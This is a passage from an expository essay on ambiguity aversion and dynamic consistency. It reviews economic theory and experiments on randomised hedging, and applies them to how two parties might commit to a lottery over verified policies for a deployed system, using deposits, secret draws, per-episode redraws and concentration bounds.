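Raiffa's argument works only if the person follows the plan after seeing the coin. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) explains why this is hard for someone who is ambiguity averse. Suppose a gambler prefers a safe lottery, with exactly even odds but a slightly smaller prize, to a bet on black or yellow. The coin lands heads, so the plan is to bet on black. But the coin carries no information about the urn, so the gambler still prefers the safe lottery and takes it. B faces the same temptation to abandon the plan after π₁ is drawn.

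Economists call a person *dynamically consistent* if they still want to carry out their original plan when the time comes. Bade proves that an ambiguity-averse person can't both be fully consistent and keep the same preferences after an independent coin toss, unless they are really a Bayesian with ordinary probabilities. She also proves that if a consistent person can randomise, a Bayesian could have made each of their choices. For example, if Party A commits to the even lottery, it behaves like a Bayesian who gives M₁ a probability of 0.25 and values both policies at 0.60.

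Giving up consistency altogether can also leave people worse off. In another of Bade's examples, a gambler can bet on an event with a known probability of 3/5, but first receives a signal whose meaning depends on an urn with unknown contents. Either signal leaves the gambler so unsure that they switch to the safe lottery, which is worse than the bet they started with. Bade therefore proposes that people stay consistent when they learn about the world but not when they learn the result of a coin toss. Such people know in advance that they won't follow the result of the toss, so they don't plan to use one.

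Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015) find in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* that dynamic consistency makes people indifferent to randomising before the uncertainty resolves. This seems to be the opposite of Bade's result, probably because Bade allows preferences after the toss to depend on the earlier plan. Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict with ambiguity aversion.

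Two organisations can use an external commitment, such as a deposit, so they don't have to settle this question. In the example, the loser of the draw can raise its guaranteed value from 0.30 to 0.45 by leaving. A deposit worth slightly more than 0.15 to each party, forfeited on withdrawal, would keep both in. More generally, a party's deposit has to cover the difference between its fallback and its lowest guarantee after any possible draw.

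Another method is to keep the draw secret and let the system carry it out. A party that hasn't seen the result still has its original guarantee, but the system's actions gradually reveal which policy is running. Suppose for simplicity that the values of the rest of the run are the same as at the start. Both parties then want to stay as long as they give π₁ a probability between 0.25 and 0.70, the same range that made the lottery acceptable.

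### Do people hedge this way?

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested Raiffa's argument directly. Participants could bet on white, with a known 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow, with unknown chances that add up to 100%. Some could also choose a coin bet. A third party would toss a fair coin after the balls had been drawn, and the experimenter would place the bet on green or yellow according to the result, so nobody could back out. The coin bet has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so it always offers a better chance than white.

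Some participants first watched short videos. One video showed the coin bet's chances for each colour of ball, and the other showed them for each result of the toss. These are the two evaluations that Saito describes.

| Videos watched | Chose the coin bet | Chose white |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 37% |
| By colour of ball | 67% | 29% |
| By result of toss | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 55% | 23% |

The groups had only 44 to 56 people each, but the effect of the first video was large. Few people seem to see the hedge's value on their own, and many more choose it once they have seen the argument. When no coin bet was on offer, the share who chose white was no lower after both videos (58%) than without videos (45%). Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that some people want a randomising device because they can't create one and commit to its result themselves.

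*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) reports an experiment that tested for the same kind of hedging in more than 400 people. Participants chose between a bag with one red and one blue chip and a bag with unknown contents that paid slightly more. Of those who made a single choice, about 50% picked the known bag. Other participants made one choice for red and one for blue, and a random draw decided which choice counted. Picking the unknown bag both times then wins with probability ½ whatever is in it. Only 25% to 29% of this group showed ambiguity aversion, so about half of the people who would otherwise have avoided the unknown bag behaved as if the draw protected them.

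Whether the random draw came before or after the chips made little difference. In a follow-up, the effect persisted when the experimenters filled the unknown bag after the draw, although the theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang imply that the draw should then give no protection. The theories may still be right about what a careful person ought to do, but many people don't seem to distinguish between the two orders.

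When the draw came first, its result stayed in a sealed envelope until everyone had chosen. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, studied what happens when people learn part of the result and can choose again. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest were blue and yellow in unknown proportions. Each colour had as many odd cards as even ones. Betting on blue for odd numbers and yellow for even numbers therefore wins with a known probability of 67/200, slightly better than betting on red. The experimenters then announced whether the winning card was odd or even, so the probability of winning that bet was no longer known, and asked people to choose again.

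About a third of the 157 participants were ambiguity averse. They violated dynamic consistency about twice as often as they violated *consequentialism*, the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter. This is some evidence that real people would commonly want to leave after losing the draw, as B does, and that an agreement needs a deposit or automatic execution more than a persuasive argument.

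### One draw or many

When a system performs many separate tasks, or episodes, the parties can also choose whether to draw a policy once for the whole deployment or draw again before each episode. In both cases, the system follows one verified policy throughout each episode.

If the lottery is drawn only once, running more episodes doesn't average out its result. If M₁ is true, one party meets its specification in only about 30% of episodes for the whole deployment, whichever policy the lottery picks. Redrawing for each episode lets both parties' averages settle near or above their joint bounds.

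To see how quickly this happens, let Xₜ be a party's score in episode t, between 0 and 1, and let J be its joint bound. Nature may choose a new model from U for every episode and may react to past draws, but it must choose each model without knowing the coming draw, and keep it for the episode. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of Xₜ is then some mₜ ≥ J. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, says that for any number s > 0, the expected value of exp(−s(Xₜ − mₜ)) is at most exp(s²/8). Multiplying these limits over T episodes and applying Markov's inequality shows that the average score is at or below J − ε with probability at most

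exp(−sTε + s²T/8).

The best choice is s = 4ε, which gives

P(average score ≤ J − ε) ≤ exp(−2Tε²).

B's joint bound is 0.10 above its fallback, and A's is 0.15 above. The table shows upper limits on the probability that a party's average is no better than 0.45.

| Episodes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 150 | 0.0012 | 0.050 |
| 300 | 0.0000014 | 0.0025 |

The size of the model set makes no difference, because only one model is true in any episode. But if the policy is drawn only once for all episodes, nature could identify it during the first episode and choose the worst model for it in the rest.

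Taking turns is even simpler. If the model never changes, using π₁ in half of the episodes and π₂ in the other half gives expected averages of exactly 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B, and no party can complain about an unlucky draw. But a fixed rota is predictable. If M₂ is true whenever π₁ runs and M₁ is true whenever π₂ runs, A's average falls to 0.40, its component bound. A fresh draw for each episode protects against this kind of coincidence.

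Fresh draws for each episode are the wrong choice, however, when one failure ends everything. In the earlier safety example, one policy is safe with probability 0.99 in model A and 0.90 in model B, and the other has these probabilities reversed. If these are the chances for a single episode, one even draw that fixes the policy for 50 independent episodes gives a probability of ½ × 0.99⁵⁰ + ½ × 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31 of no failure in either model. With fresh draws, the probability is 0.945⁵⁰ ≈ 0.06. A single draw never does worse on this measure, because the average of two probabilities' 50th powers is at least the 50th power of their average.

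Repetition can also replace some of the outside enforcement. Suppose the agreement ends for good if either party walks out, and each episode is followed by another with probability c. If B has just lost a draw, it gains 0.15 now by leaving but loses 0.10 in each later episode, an expected total loss of 0.10 × c/(1 − c). B therefore stays if c is at least 0.6, and A, which has more to lose, stays if c is at least 0.5. Repetition doesn't help if everyone knows which episode will be the last. The loser of the final draw has no reason to stay, so the agreement has no value in the last episode, then none in the one before it, and so on back to the first.
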